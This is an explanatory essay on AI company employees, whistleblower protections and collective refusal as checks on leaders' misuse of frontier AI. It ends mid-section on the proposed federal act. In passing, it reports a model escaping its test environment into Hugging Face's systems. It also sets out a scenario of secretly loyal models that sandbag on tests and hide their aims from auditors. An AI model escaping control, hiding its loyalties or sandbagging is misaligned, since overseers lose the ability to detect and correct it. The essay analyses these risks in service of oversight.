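# AI company employees and whistleblowers as a check on the misuse of frontier AI

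## What employees know, what kept them silent, and the 2024 "Right to Warn" letter

Frontier AI companies develop the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time; OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. Their employees can restrain the people in charge by refusing to do the work or by telling others what they know. A whistleblower is a current or former worker who reports wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it, inside or outside the organisation.

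Misuse by leaders is harmful, reckless or illegitimate use of AI by the people who control it, above all company executives and governments. An executive might secretly have a model trained to favour his own interests, or a government might use one against its critics. Companies have filters and account bans to stop misuse by customers, such as a criminal who asks a chatbot for help with a hack, but filters are little help against leaders, who decide what the filters do. Only people close enough to see this kind of misuse can object to it.

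Employees often know things about their companies' AI systems that outsiders do not. *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter from June 2024 (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024), said that companies hold non-public information about what their systems can and cannot do, how well their protective measures work, and how high the risk of different harms is. Companies then had weak duties to share some of this with governments and no duty to share it with civil society, though laws such as California's SB 53 have since added to those duties. Lawrence Lessig, the signatories' unpaid lawyer, called employees "an important line of safety defense", as quoted in TIME's *Employees Say OpenAI and Google DeepMind Are Hiding Dangers From the Public*.

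That knowledge is mostly about models, though, and recognizing misuse by leaders can depend as much on knowing their private instructions as on test results. An engineer who notices an odd training run may not know who asked for it or why. Employees can probably report more reliably on what a system does than on how its owners plan to use it.

An employee who sees something wrong can object inside the company, disclose it outside, or refuse to take part, if necessary by resigning. Objecting inside requires the least sacrifice, but it depends on the goodwill of people who may themselves be the problem. Disclosure brings in someone with power over the company, but exposes the employee to dismissal or a lawsuit. Resigning withdraws the employee's labour, but tells the public very little if the employee cannot speak afterwards. In an interview for *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024), the former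 researcher Daniel Kokotajlo said that by August 2024 nearly half of the OpenAI staff who had worked on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left within several months. Outsiders could count the departures, but the documents OpenAI had been asking departing staff to sign made it harder to learn the reasons.

### What silenced people in 2024

Confidentiality agreements were the first obstacle to speaking out. Most technology companies require staff to keep company information secret, and few people object to that in principle. The letter's signatories objected to the breadth of their agreements, which let them raise concerns only with the companies that might be failing to address them.

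A non-disparagement agreement goes further, because the worker promises not to criticise the company even if the criticism reveals no secret. On 17 May 2024 Kelsey Piper of Vox reported that OpenAI's exit agreement bound former employees to such a promise for life. Piper added, in a passage reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison, that even acknowledging the agreement would violate it, and that anyone who declined to sign could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. For many, that stake was probably worth millions of dollars. Signatories also had to keep the terms secret "now and forever", according to the extracts in *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*. Outsiders therefore couldn't tell whether a former employee who kept quiet had no complaints or had signed the agreement.

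In July 2024, whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, that OpenAI's agreements could penalise workers who took concerns to federal regulators, and required workers to waive their right to whistleblower awards. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers* suggests that these terms broke federal law, if the whistleblowers read the contracts correctly.

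US law gave AI employees little protection, because whistleblower statutes mostly cover reports of illegal acts, and much of what worried these employees was legal. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a patchwork of laws, with no single federal statute covering all whistleblowers. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act protects warnings of a "substantial and specific" danger, but only from government employees. Most states protect only reports of legal violations, though New York is an exception. The paper gives the example of an OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. If an employee had foreseen this and warned a government body, it is unclear whether the law would have protected them from punishment.

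Stephen Kohn, a whistleblower lawyer, thinks the gap in legal protection is narrower than the signatories feared. About 45 states, including California, recognise public-policy exceptions to an employer's freedom to dismiss staff, and Kohn thinks a valid concern about a catastrophic impact should qualify, as Whistleblower Network News reported. He may well be right, but such an exception mainly gives a dismissed worker an argument to make in court afterwards, which offers little reassurance to someone deciding whether to risk a career.

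The gap between illegal and dangerous conduct is a particular problem when the danger comes from leaders. A government can often legalize its own use of AI in advance, and an executive who uses a company's models to gain political influence may not violate any statute.

### Kokotajlo's choice

Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 as a governance researcher. According to VentureBeat's summary of his posts, he expected the company to invest more in safety research as its systems became more capable, and he lost confidence in it and resigned when he judged that it had not. Under the exit papers, he had to choose between his equity, worth nearly $2 million according to Sayidali and colleagues, and his freedom to criticise the company. He refused to sign, and a TIME profile gives his reason as "freedom to speak up".

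OpenAI backed down within a week of Piper's report. On 18 May its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He called the provision a mistake and said he had not known about it. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* reproduces his statement. Four days later Piper published leaked documents that made his claim not to have known harder to accept. Business Insider reported that they included incorporation papers from April 2023 that gave sweeping powers to the company that handles OpenAI's equity. Altman had signed the papers, though this does not prove that he had read the clauses.

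On 23 May OpenAI told former employees that it had not cancelled and would not cancel any vested units, whether or not they had signed, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). Quartz reported that it also promised to drop the clause from its standard exit papers and to release former staff from it, unless the clause was mutual. Kokotajlo therefore kept his equity, though he could not have known he would when he refused to sign. OpenAI acted because of press coverage, which relied on people who leaked documents the company wanted secret.

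### The letter of 4 June 2024

Twelve days after that message, Kokotajlo and twelve others published their letter. Eleven of the thirteen came from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind.

| Company and status | Signed by name | Anonymous |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, former | Jacob Hilton, Daniel Kokotajlo, William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright, Daniel Ziegler | 2 |
| OpenAI, current | none | 4 |
| Google DeepMind, former | Ramana Kumar | 0 |
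| Google DeepMind, current | Neel Nanda (earlier at Anthropic) | 0 |

Nobody still working at OpenAI signed by name. Three prominent AI scientists endorsed the letter: Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell.

The diagnosis is short. AI companies have strong financial incentives to avoid oversight, and the signatories did not believe that special corporate structures (OpenAI, for instance, had a nonprofit board) were enough to change this. While governments lack effective oversight, current and former employees are among the few people who can hold the companies to account. Contracts gag them, the law protects the wrong kind of report, and some of them feared retaliation, meaning dismissal, loss of pay or other punishment for speaking. They asked companies for four commitments:

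1. To make or enforce no agreement that bars criticism over risk-related concerns, and not to punish such criticism by interfering with vested economic benefits.
2. To set up a verifiably anonymous way for current and former employees to raise concerns with the board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation that has relevant expertise.
3. To support a culture of open criticism, in which staff past and present may take concerns to the same three bodies or to the public, so long as they protect trade secrets and other intellectual property.
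4. Not to retaliate against people who publicly share risk-related confidential information after other processes have failed.

The last request is the bold one because it covers confidential information as well as opinion. The signatories accept that employees should never release confidential information unnecessarily, and that they should use an adequate anonymous process first once one exists. Until then, employees should remain free to go to the public. The letter leaves open two questions that a company and a worried employee would likely answer differently: who decides whether a process is adequate or has failed, and what happens when the evidence of a danger is itself a trade secret.

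The letter names risks ranging from entrenched inequality to manipulation and misinformation to human extinction after a loss of control over AI. It does not name misuse by leaders, but the phrase "risk-related concerns" is broad enough to cover it, and the complaint about companies that escape oversight applies to it directly.

### How the companies and the press responded

OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial". It pointed to an anonymous "integrity hotline" and to its new Safety and Security Committee, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). The hotline had already existed since April 2024, so the signatories were asking for more than that. Google DeepMind made no public comment and did not answer TIME's questions.

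Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* said that anyone hoping for dramatic allegations would be disappointed. Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in the *New York Times* article that accompanied the letter was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in Bing without proper testing, which Microsoft denied. Platformer also wrote that people who sign such letters seldom connect their fears to specific products and decisions, or describe what safe development would look like.

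Platformer itself offered the obvious reply, that the letter was complaining about confidentiality in the first place. OpenAI had by then lifted most of its non-disparagement terms, so its former staff could criticise it in general, but they still had a duty to protect confidential information, which covers specifics. This explains why the letter gave so few specifics, but it doesn't show that there was anything worse to tell. The reply is less convincing on the second criticism, since people can describe what safe development would look like without revealing a company's secrets.

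### Which requests companies have met

OpenAI was the first frontier company to publish its internal reporting policy, in October 2024, and it replaced the three-page text with a thirteen-page one in January 2026, according to AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026). AIWI is the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a non-profit that supports insiders and campaigns for published policies. Anthropic published a policy in December 2025, but it covers only breaches of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing severe risks from its models, according to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025). Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not published full policies by June 2026, when the Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence for its *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, scored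 the policies from 0 to 10 on 29 points, relying partly on the companies' own survey answers. A zero can mean only that the institute found no information.

| Provision | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy and non-disparagement terms cannot block safety reports | 9 | 7 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Anonymous two-way reporting | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Separate channel for complaints about senior executives | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
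| Protection for responsible disclosure to the media | 0 | 5 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Overall | 5.7 | 5.4 | 5.6 | 4.7 | 1.0 |

The individual scores may not all be reliable. OpenAI gets no points for anonymous two-way reporting, although its policy describes such reporting. It gets full marks for having a channel for complaints about executives, but AIWI could not find one in the same policy.

The letter's request on non-disparagement has come closest to being met. OpenAI dropped its non-disparagement clause, except in mutual agreements. In July 2024, Anthropic publicly renounced such clauses in severance agreements. But the Future of Life Institute reports that Meta is enforcing one against a former director, Sarah Wynn-Williams, who could owe $50,000 for each breach.

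Anonymous reporting is about half achieved, partly because SB 53 now requires an internal anonymous channel. But the channels lead back into the company. At OpenAI, reports go to the compliance team. AIWI found that under Anthropic's December 2025 policy, reports went to the executive responsible for the scaling policy, or to the company's president if the report was about that executive. This arrangement is reasonable for catching a careless team, but poorly suited to catching misconduct by the president.

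OpenAI's policy bears this out. OpenAI (2026) distinguishes misconduct, which means breaking a law or company policy or creating a workplace safety hazard, from "AI safety concerns". The company investigates misconduct and explicitly protects staff who refuse to take part in misconduct from retaliation. For a safety concern, it reviews whether the right decision makers are deciding, or have decided, on sufficient information. If the concern is about those decision makers, the review may find no problem. The policy protects good-faith reports of both kinds, but it has the same gap as the law because it doesn't explicitly protect someone who refuses work that is lawful, permitted and dangerous.

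None of the companies publishes figures on how its internal reporting system performs, so it is hard to say whether they have built a culture of open criticism. In interviews and an anonymous survey for AIWI's *AI Companies*, many insiders did not know or understand their employer's reporting system, and some expected quiet retribution for using it. AIWI is a campaign group, and its findings cannot show how common these problems are. The Information reported that when AIWI asked companies to publish their policies, one company sent it a cease-and-desist letter. AIWI also warns that a company's promise not to retaliate may not be enforceable in court, and cites research that found over 90% of corporate retaliation cases involved people who had reported internally. That figure is less alarming than it sounds, because most whistleblowers try internal channels first.

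Companies have done least about the request to protect people who go public. Google's full marks in the table are based on a policy that outsiders cannot read. OpenAI's policy lets staff go to a regulator, the police or Congress without telling the company, but treats unauthorised disclosure to the media as misconduct. When it announced the policy, OpenAI (2026) added that current and former employees still may not reveal trade secrets, except in legally protected disclosures. European law protects public disclosure in some circumstances, as the policy's appendix for EU staff acknowledges. But OpenAI does not promise to protect an employee in San Francisco who tries every internal channel and then gives a newspaper confidential evidence of a danger that breaks no law.

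## How refusal by employees can restrain leaders, and how automation weakens it

An employee who cannot safely talk to a newspaper can still refuse to do the work. The "many hands" argument is that this possibility restrains leaders, because large undertakings need the cooperation of many people, any of whom may refuse. It has three premises:

1. Rulers and executives depend on other people to carry out their plans.
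2. Those people can withhold their cooperation.
3. Leaders who expect refusal hold back.

If the argument is right, employees can restrain a leader for years without refusing anything, which makes the effect hard to measure.

### Where the argument comes from

In the early 1550s a French student, Étienne de La Boétie, asked in *The Discourse of Voluntary Servitude* why whole nations suffer under a tyrant who "has no other power than the power they give him". He pointed out that a tyrant has only two eyes and two hands, so he must borrow from his subjects the eyes that spy on them and the arms that beat them. La Boétie argued that they could free themselves by refusing to serve him, without having to attack him.

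David Hume wrote in *Of the First Principles of Government* that a Roman emperor might drive his harmless subjects like animals, but had to lead his own guards "like men, by their opinion". A ruler needs the goodwill of the few who supply the force, even if he can manage without most other people's. The researchers and engineers who can train and run the models hold the equivalent position at an AI company.

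The political scientist Gene Sharp built a theory of nonviolent resistance on the same idea, which Brian Martin calls the consent theory of power in *Gene Sharp's Theory of Power*. In *The Role of Power in Nonviolent Struggle*, Sharp (1990) argued that for refusal to work, many people must refuse at once and keep refusing when the ruler punishes them. They also need organisations of their own, because otherwise the ruler can deal with them one by one. Sharp's account also suggests that leaders might hold back before anyone refuses, because power can be "a reserve capacity, having influence merely by its existence". But none of these writers measured how often people refuse, and many armies have obeyed their rulers.

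The political theorist Dennis Thompson used a similar phrase, "the problem of many hands", for something else. His 1980 article on the moral responsibility of public officials argued that when many officials contribute to a decision, it is hard to say who is responsible for the result. That difficulty makes refusal less likely. A bigger project has more people who might refuse, but each may feel less responsible for what it does.

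Two recent documents apply the argument to AI. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a research report on how a small group could use AI to seize power, starts from the observation that even dictators need soldiers, civil servants and workers. AI companies had a similar safeguard in April 2025, because hiding a secret loyalty in a prominent model took so much technical work that Forethought thought it would be very difficult to do unnoticed. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the values and behaviour the company wants from its model Claude, makes the same historical point and warns that advanced AI could remove the need for people's cooperation.

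### An illustration with numbers

Suppose that a leader's plan needs n people, that it fails if any one of them refuses, and that each refuses independently with probability p. The plan then goes ahead with probability (1 − p)^n. If p is 5%, a plan that needs 50 people goes ahead about 8% of the time, and a plan that needs five people goes ahead about 77% of the time. The larger plan usually fails even though each person would go along 19 times out of 20. These numbers are invented, and only show how much the argument depends on its assumptions.

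Even an employee who is easy to replace can disclose a plan. If k people know about the plan and each tells an outsider with probability q, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − (1 − q)^k. With q at 2%, that is about 87% if 100 people know and 10% if five do. A company can replace an engineer who refuses, but the engineer still knows about the plan, and the replacement may know too. But disclosure can stop the plan only if the outsider can act on the information.

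Real companies break the assumptions behind the refusal figure, mostly in ways that help the leader.

| Assumption | Chance that the plan goes ahead |
|---|---|
| 50 indispensable people, each with a 5% chance of refusing | 8% |
| 50 indispensable people, but money cuts the chance of refusing to 1% | 61% |
| 50 indispensable people, but only five understand enough to object | 77% |
| 50 people, with one equally hesitant substitute ready for each | 88% |
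| 50 people who all make the same choice, with a 5% chance that it is to refuse | 95% |

Having one substitute for each person removes most of the protection, because a post stays empty only if both candidates refuse. Similar views reduce the protection even more, since fifty people who think alike provide no more than one, and a leader who can choose the team will probably choose people who agree with him. Knowledge is also often fragmented in AI development, so someone who cleans data or speeds up a training run may not know what the model is for.

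La Boétie recognised that money can discourage refusal. He wrote that half a dozen favourites keep the tyrant in power, six hundred people profit under them, and six thousand under those, until almost as many people gain from tyranny as would prefer liberty. Employees with equity are in a milder version of this position, even without exit terms like OpenAI's old ones.

Employees also influence each other, which can make refusal more or less likely. An engineer who would never refuse alone may do so after ten colleagues have. The arithmetic omits this influence, but staff at AI companies have tried to use it.

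### What employees have achieved together

Sharp separates symbolic protest, such as marches and vigils, from noncooperation, such as strikes. AI workers have mostly protested, but some have also refused to cooperate.

In 2018 Google had a Pentagon contract for Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage. Gizmodo reported that May that nearly 4,000 employees had signed a letter asking the company to cancel the contract and promise never to build warfare technology, and that about a dozen had resigned. In June Google told staff it would not renew the contract, and then published principles that ruled out AI for weapons. Bloomberg reported that nine engineers had also refused to build a security feature that Google needed for sensitive military contracts, and that a senior executive then said the company would postpone it. The nine were a tiny part of Google's workforce, but the company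 needed that particular work and may have feared that others would join them.

The Google employees' success against Project Maven did not last. The Pentagon continued the project with other contractors, and in February 2025 Google removed the weapons pledge from its principles. Even when staff stop their own company from helping a government, the government can turn to a competitor.

OpenAI's staff threatened a much larger refusal in November 2023, in support of their chief executive, Sam Altman. The board had removed him on 17 November, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. OpenAI announced his return less than a week after his removal, and three of the four directors who had removed him left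 the board.

Conditions for the threat were close to ideal. The signatories were hard to replace, nearly unanimous, and had other jobs to go to. They also had money at stake, since a planned sale of employee shares valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. This is probably the clearest case of AI workers forcing a decision on the people in charge, and they used their power against the only body that could dismiss the chief executive. Whether or not the board was right to dismiss him, the episode is a problem for anyone who counts on employees to restrain executives, because a leader whose staff support him can use the company's dependence on them against the board.

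In February 2026 the US Department of War (the Pentagon) was pressing AI companies to loosen their limits on military use, and Anthropic had refused. Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter titled "We Will Not Be Divided". They asked their leaders to keep refusing to let the department use their models for domestic mass surveillance and for killing people without human oversight, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic*. The signatories thought the government was playing the companies off against each other. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* quotes them as writing that this strategy "only works if none of us know where the others stand". A joint letter is a sensible answer to Sharp's worry about people whom a ruler can deal with one by one.

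It was still a petition, because the signatories asked executives to refuse but did not commit to refusing themselves. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department within days. Altman said the agreement prohibited domestic mass surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force. Whether the signatories got what they wanted therefore depends on how firmly those terms bind the department.

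"Pacing the Frontier", a statement of 28 July 2026, asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that ever becomes necessary (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). It attracted 1,134 signatures on its first day (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026), and Willison (2026) later counted 1,324. A week before the statement, OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, and Altman said afterwards that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026).

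The number of signatures is weak evidence of whether employees would resist their leaders, because some of the leaders signed, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. OpenAI said it hoped to contribute to the work, in a statement that Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories wanted a way to slow the whole industry, which no company's staff can do alone, and they did not threaten to stop working. In November Amodei went further and proposed a law under which companies would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to build the next one. That could restrain an executive who is racing ahead, but it would do little about a government that misuses the models it already has.

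### What changes when AI does the work

In all of these cases, the companies still needed their engineers. Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude wrote over 90% of its code contributions in September. In a September post on the pace of AI development, the company estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. It based this estimate on ratings from its own models, and people still supervised the work.

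Engineers still direct the work and review the results, so these figures don't mean that Anthropic could dismiss nine out of ten of them. They can still refuse, and a mass resignation would still hurt the company. But each engineer now contributes over 45 times as much code a day as in 2024, according to the filing. Someone who oversees that much code probably examines each part less closely and is less likely to notice a hidden purpose. As models take over directing research too, a leader's plan will need fewer people, and fewer will know about it. In the illustration, if only one person besides the leader is left, the plan goes ahead 95% of the time and the chance of disclosure is 2%.

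Forethought describes how an executive could take advantage of this. He replaces his researchers with AI systems that obey him, and orders them to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to him. Those models make their successors loyal to him too, until armies and governments are running systems that will obey him when he asks. No other human has to take part or even know. A head of state could act more openly by insisting that military robots and AI civil servants put his orders first. If people then went on strike, AI could do their jobs. It could even replace the ruler's closest supporters, La Boétie's half-dozen favourites.

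This scenario requires AI far more capable than the systems of April 2025, and institutions willing to give it important work. Smaller abuses require much less. For example, an executive who privately uses an unreleased model to plan a political campaign, or to evade his own board's oversight, may not need any employee's help even now.

### Could models refuse instead?

If AI systems do the work that people used to do, developers could train them to refuse as those people might have. Anthropic wants Claude to think of itself as "one (perhaps many)" of the hands that an illegitimate seizure of power requires. The company compares Claude's refusal to that of a soldier who won't fire on peaceful protesters, and says this applies "even if the request comes from Anthropic itself." Claude should never help with the most extreme and flagrant seizures of power, whatever the instructions. In less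 extreme cases, it should judge whether the process is fair and whether the people gaining power are accountable and acting openly. Anthropic lists hidden loyalties in AI systems among its examples of illegitimate conduct.

*Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, a commentary in the *California Law Review*, observes that conscientious objection is normally reserved for beings with real moral commitments, such as soldiers and doctors. For restraining leaders, though, whether a model refuses reliably matters more than whether its refusal is sincere.

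A model successfully trained to refuse to help with misuse could be much more reliable than an employee, because it has no salary or equity to lose. But copies of a model are likely to make the same choice, so a thousand of them add little more protection than one. If a leader finds wording that persuades one copy, it will probably persuade the others. A leader could also hide a plan from the models by dividing it into innocent-looking tasks. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude often has limited context and cannot always verify what people tell it.

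More fundamentally, leaders control the training that shapes what a model will refuse to do. Anthropic asks Claude not to lie, sabotage or escape to resist legitimate correction, even when it objects to its instructions. This is reasonable because nobody can yet verify that a model's values are sound enough to trust it with a veto over its own retraining. Claude need not accept correction from a faction that bypasses the company's official decision-making. But if the executives who control the official process decide to train the refusals out, Claude's disposition to refuse will not stop them. Anthropic says it has internal mechanisms to prevent harmful training and deployment through official channels, and these mechanisms presumably depend on people.

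Lawfare objects that a real constitution limits the ruler to protect the ruled, and that Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* does not set out to do this. Anthropic can also amend the document easily. Zvi Mowshowitz defends this in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, arguing that the document is still an early draft and will need to change. The current text covers Anthropic's mainline, general-access models, and Anthropic says some of its specialised models do not fully fit it. Those exceptions matter because a government or an executive may well want a specialised model.

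Employees can refuse to help a leader and can also tell others what they were asked to do, but a model that refuses reliably would replace only the first of these checks. Anthropic generally prefers Claude to raise concerns or decline rather than intervene on its own, since a mistaken or manipulated model could do harm by acting on a false suspicion. A leader whose model refuses can then try another model, and outsiders may never find out. Forethought would go further and have AI systems alert independent parties when someone asks for help with a coup. This would restore some of the chance of disclosure, but only if the alert goes to someone the leader doesn't control.

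Forethought also recommends sharing powerful capabilities more widely, so that no small group has much better AI than everyone else. Employees and auditors would have access to the best research models, and companies would usually give the public access to models that are good at strategy. Sharing is harder for hacking and weapons research because each additional user adds a risk of misuse by outsiders, so Forethought would limit these capabilities to several trusted bodies that can watch each other. But an executive who wanted to restrict access to himself would also cite security, and employees may struggle to tell whether the concern is real.

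Rules on internal use could require companies to record what staff and executives do with models, have several people review the code used in training, and assign different stages of development to different human teams. These rules would make leaders depend on employees again. If ten people must each approve an illegitimate training run, and each has an independent 5% chance of refusing, the run still goes ahead about 60% of the time. The rules would also slow honest work. Researchers sometimes have good reasons to train a model without safeguards, or to give one a secret loyalty to practise detecting it. Forethought suggests allowing such work but checking it against the person's official duties, or requiring several people to sign off. A determined leader might still abolish the rules or choose people who will approve anything.

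Secretly loyal models could defeat all of these measures. Such a model might refuse improper requests from everyone except the person it serves, and deliberately perform badly on tests to hide what it can do. Forethought wrote in 2025 that researchers had already trained models to hide their aims, but that the deception was still basic and easy to detect. Auditors would need access to the model's inner workings, its training data and preferably the code to detect more sophisticated deception, and they might still fail if the company's AI were much better than theirs. Forethought therefore wants legal protection for whistleblowers as a failsafe, but that works only if someone inside the company still knows enough to report.

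## What the law protects: California's SB 53 and the proposed federal act

The law can make it less risky for employees to report what they already know, but it cannot reveal to them what their company's leaders are planning. American lawmakers have written two measures to protect such reporting. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since January 2026. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act is a federal bill from May 2025 that Congress has not passed. LawAI, a legal research institute, traces the bill to the Right to Warn letter and the controversy over OpenAI's exit papers.

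SB 53 applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained or started training a model with more than 10^26 calculations. Those with annual revenue over $500 million are "large" frontier developers and have extra duties. In January 2026, LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* listed only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known frontier developers, though others have probably crossed the threshold since. SB 53 gives special rights to some employees of frontier developers, called "covered employees". The rest rely on section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, which protects employees in every industry who report illegal conduct.

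| | SB 53: covered employees | Section 1102.5: all California employees | Proposed federal act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Any employee, but not contractors | Current and former employees and independent contractors |
| What they may report | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53's transparency rules | Any violation of law, including a breach of SB 53 | A violation of federal law involving AI, a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger", or a security lapse that could let someone take advanced AI |
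| To whom | The Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem | A government or law enforcement agency, a public inquiry, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem | Regulators, law enforcement, the Attorney General, any member or committee of Congress, a supervisor, or a colleague with authority to act |
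| What they must believe | Reasonable cause to believe the report | Reasonable cause to believe the report | Reasonable belief |
| What they can get after retaliation | Temporary court orders and attorney's fees, on top of other state remedies | Damages and court orders | Reinstatement, double back pay with interest, compensatory damages and legal costs |

No column includes the press.

### What SB 53 covers

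It is unclear who counts as a covered employee. LawAI says the term could include anyone who works on information security, since theft of a model can be a critical safety incident, or only the few safety team members who handle catastrophic risks. The courts may have to decide, so employees may not know whether they are protected before they speak.

The definition of catastrophic risk is more precise. The text in Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* requires a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

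1. Give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
2. Carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight.
3. Evade the control of its developer or user.

This list leaves out most misuse by leaders. LawAI points out that the risk of a cyberattack or theft doesn't count, however large the scale, if a person directs the model to commit it. Expert help with a weapon is an exception and counts whoever asks for it. The definition also excludes lawful activity of the federal government. Luskin (2025) objects in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* that lawful government activity can still be dangerous, and gives the example of atomic bomb tests in Nevada.

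The threshold is high even for the kinds of danger that qualify. Neither a risk of 49 deaths nor a risk of hundreds of deaths in separate incidents meets it. New York's AI law relies on an older state statute, which protects reports of "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety" and can cover serious harm to one person.

SB 53's transparency rules offer a second route, which is probably more useful against leaders. Large developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and must not make materially false or misleading statements about those risks or how they manage them. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Breaking any of these rules is illegal, so section 1102.5 protects every employee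 who reports a breach, and the employee does not have to estimate deaths. LawAI considers this the law's main success because it protects employees who correct a company's public safety claims, though only if they do so by telling the authorities or someone with authority inside the company.

It is less certain who would act on a report. LawAI notes that California's Attorney General has no clear mandate to act on a danger that doesn't break any law, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over catastrophic AI risks.

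### Reporting inside the company, and going to court

Large developers must also give covered employees an anonymous way to report internally. Section 1107.1, as published by FindLaw, requires monthly updates to the person who made the report and quarterly briefings for officers and directors. An officer or director accused in the report does not get the briefing. This exclusion partly addresses the worry that internal reports will reach the people responsible, but the accused executive's subordinates may still run the investigation.

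Anonymous reports may not stay anonymous in practice. LawAI points out that nothing in the law explicitly stops a company from trying to work out who made a report, which is easier if only a small safety team can use the channel. Employees can use the channel if they act in "good faith", but the law protects them from retaliation only if they had "reasonable cause" for their belief. An employee with an honest but weak suspicion could therefore use the channel properly and have no claim under SB 53 if the company identified and dismissed them.

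In court, a covered employee must first show that the report was more likely than not a contributing factor in the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same for legitimate reasons even without the report. While the case continues, a judge can order temporary relief if there is reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the law. In deciding, the judge must consider whether the punishment would frighten other employees. The order stays in force during an appeal.

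These orders probably matter more than the fine, which is at most $10,000 for each violation of the whistleblower rules. Other violations of SB 53 can cost $1 million. Luskin criticizes SB 53 for not spelling out back pay or damages and for still permitting forced arbitration, a private process that workers often have to accept in their contracts. LawAI is less worried about damages because it expects the Labor Code's existing remedies to apply.

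Some critics think the law protects employees too much. *More on SB 53*, a newsletter article from before the law passed, called it a "layoff shield" because an employee facing dismissal could file a weak claim and block the decision for months. The article argued that the standard for a temporary order is low and that the order stays in force during an appeal. It also warned that quarterly briefings would create records that lawyers could use in unrelated lawsuits, and that companies would respond with box-checking. The final law kept the temporary orders and the briefings. But a judge still needs reason to believe that the company broke the law before issuing an order, and the company may dismiss someone for unrelated conduct. The risk of abuse is modest, particularly if courts read "covered employee" narrowly.

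### How the California law became narrower

Earlier drafts of SB 53 protected more people. In July 2025 the bill covered contractors as well as employees, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025). The San Francisco Public Press reports that early drafts also covered board members and corporate officers. Amendments between 2 and 5 September limited the new protections to covered employees. In a later analysis, the Assembly committee wrote that the bill had become narrower "to address opposition concerns", citing the removal of independent audits as one example.

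The bill's sponsor, state senator Scott Wiener, told the newspaper he could not recall the reasons for the late amendments. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, said companies had worried about their trade secrets. Gandhi also thought that if too many people had protection, more of them would use it unfairly. These concerns are a reason to limit who can receive a report, but a weaker reason to exclude contractors, who often test models for dangerous behaviour and may see the same evidence as employees.

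SB 53 does protect some reports made before harm occurs, contrary to the newspaper's comparison table. Section 1107.1 covers warnings about catastrophic risks, which by definition concern harm that may not have happened yet, and reports of transparency breaches, which require no harm. The newspaper seems to have mistaken the definition of a critical safety incident, which helps determine who is protected, for the list of what they may report. Its other main criticism is correct, since the amendments did exclude many people who could notice a danger.

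The public may learn little about how often employees use the law. According to the California Legislature's digest of the bill, covered employees' reports are exempt from public-records requests. The exemption protects the employees but makes it hard to tell whether the law works.

### What the federal bill would add

Three Republican and three Democratic U.S. senators, led by Chuck Grassley, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. The bill has no threshold for deaths or damage, and it would protect reports of two kinds of problem.

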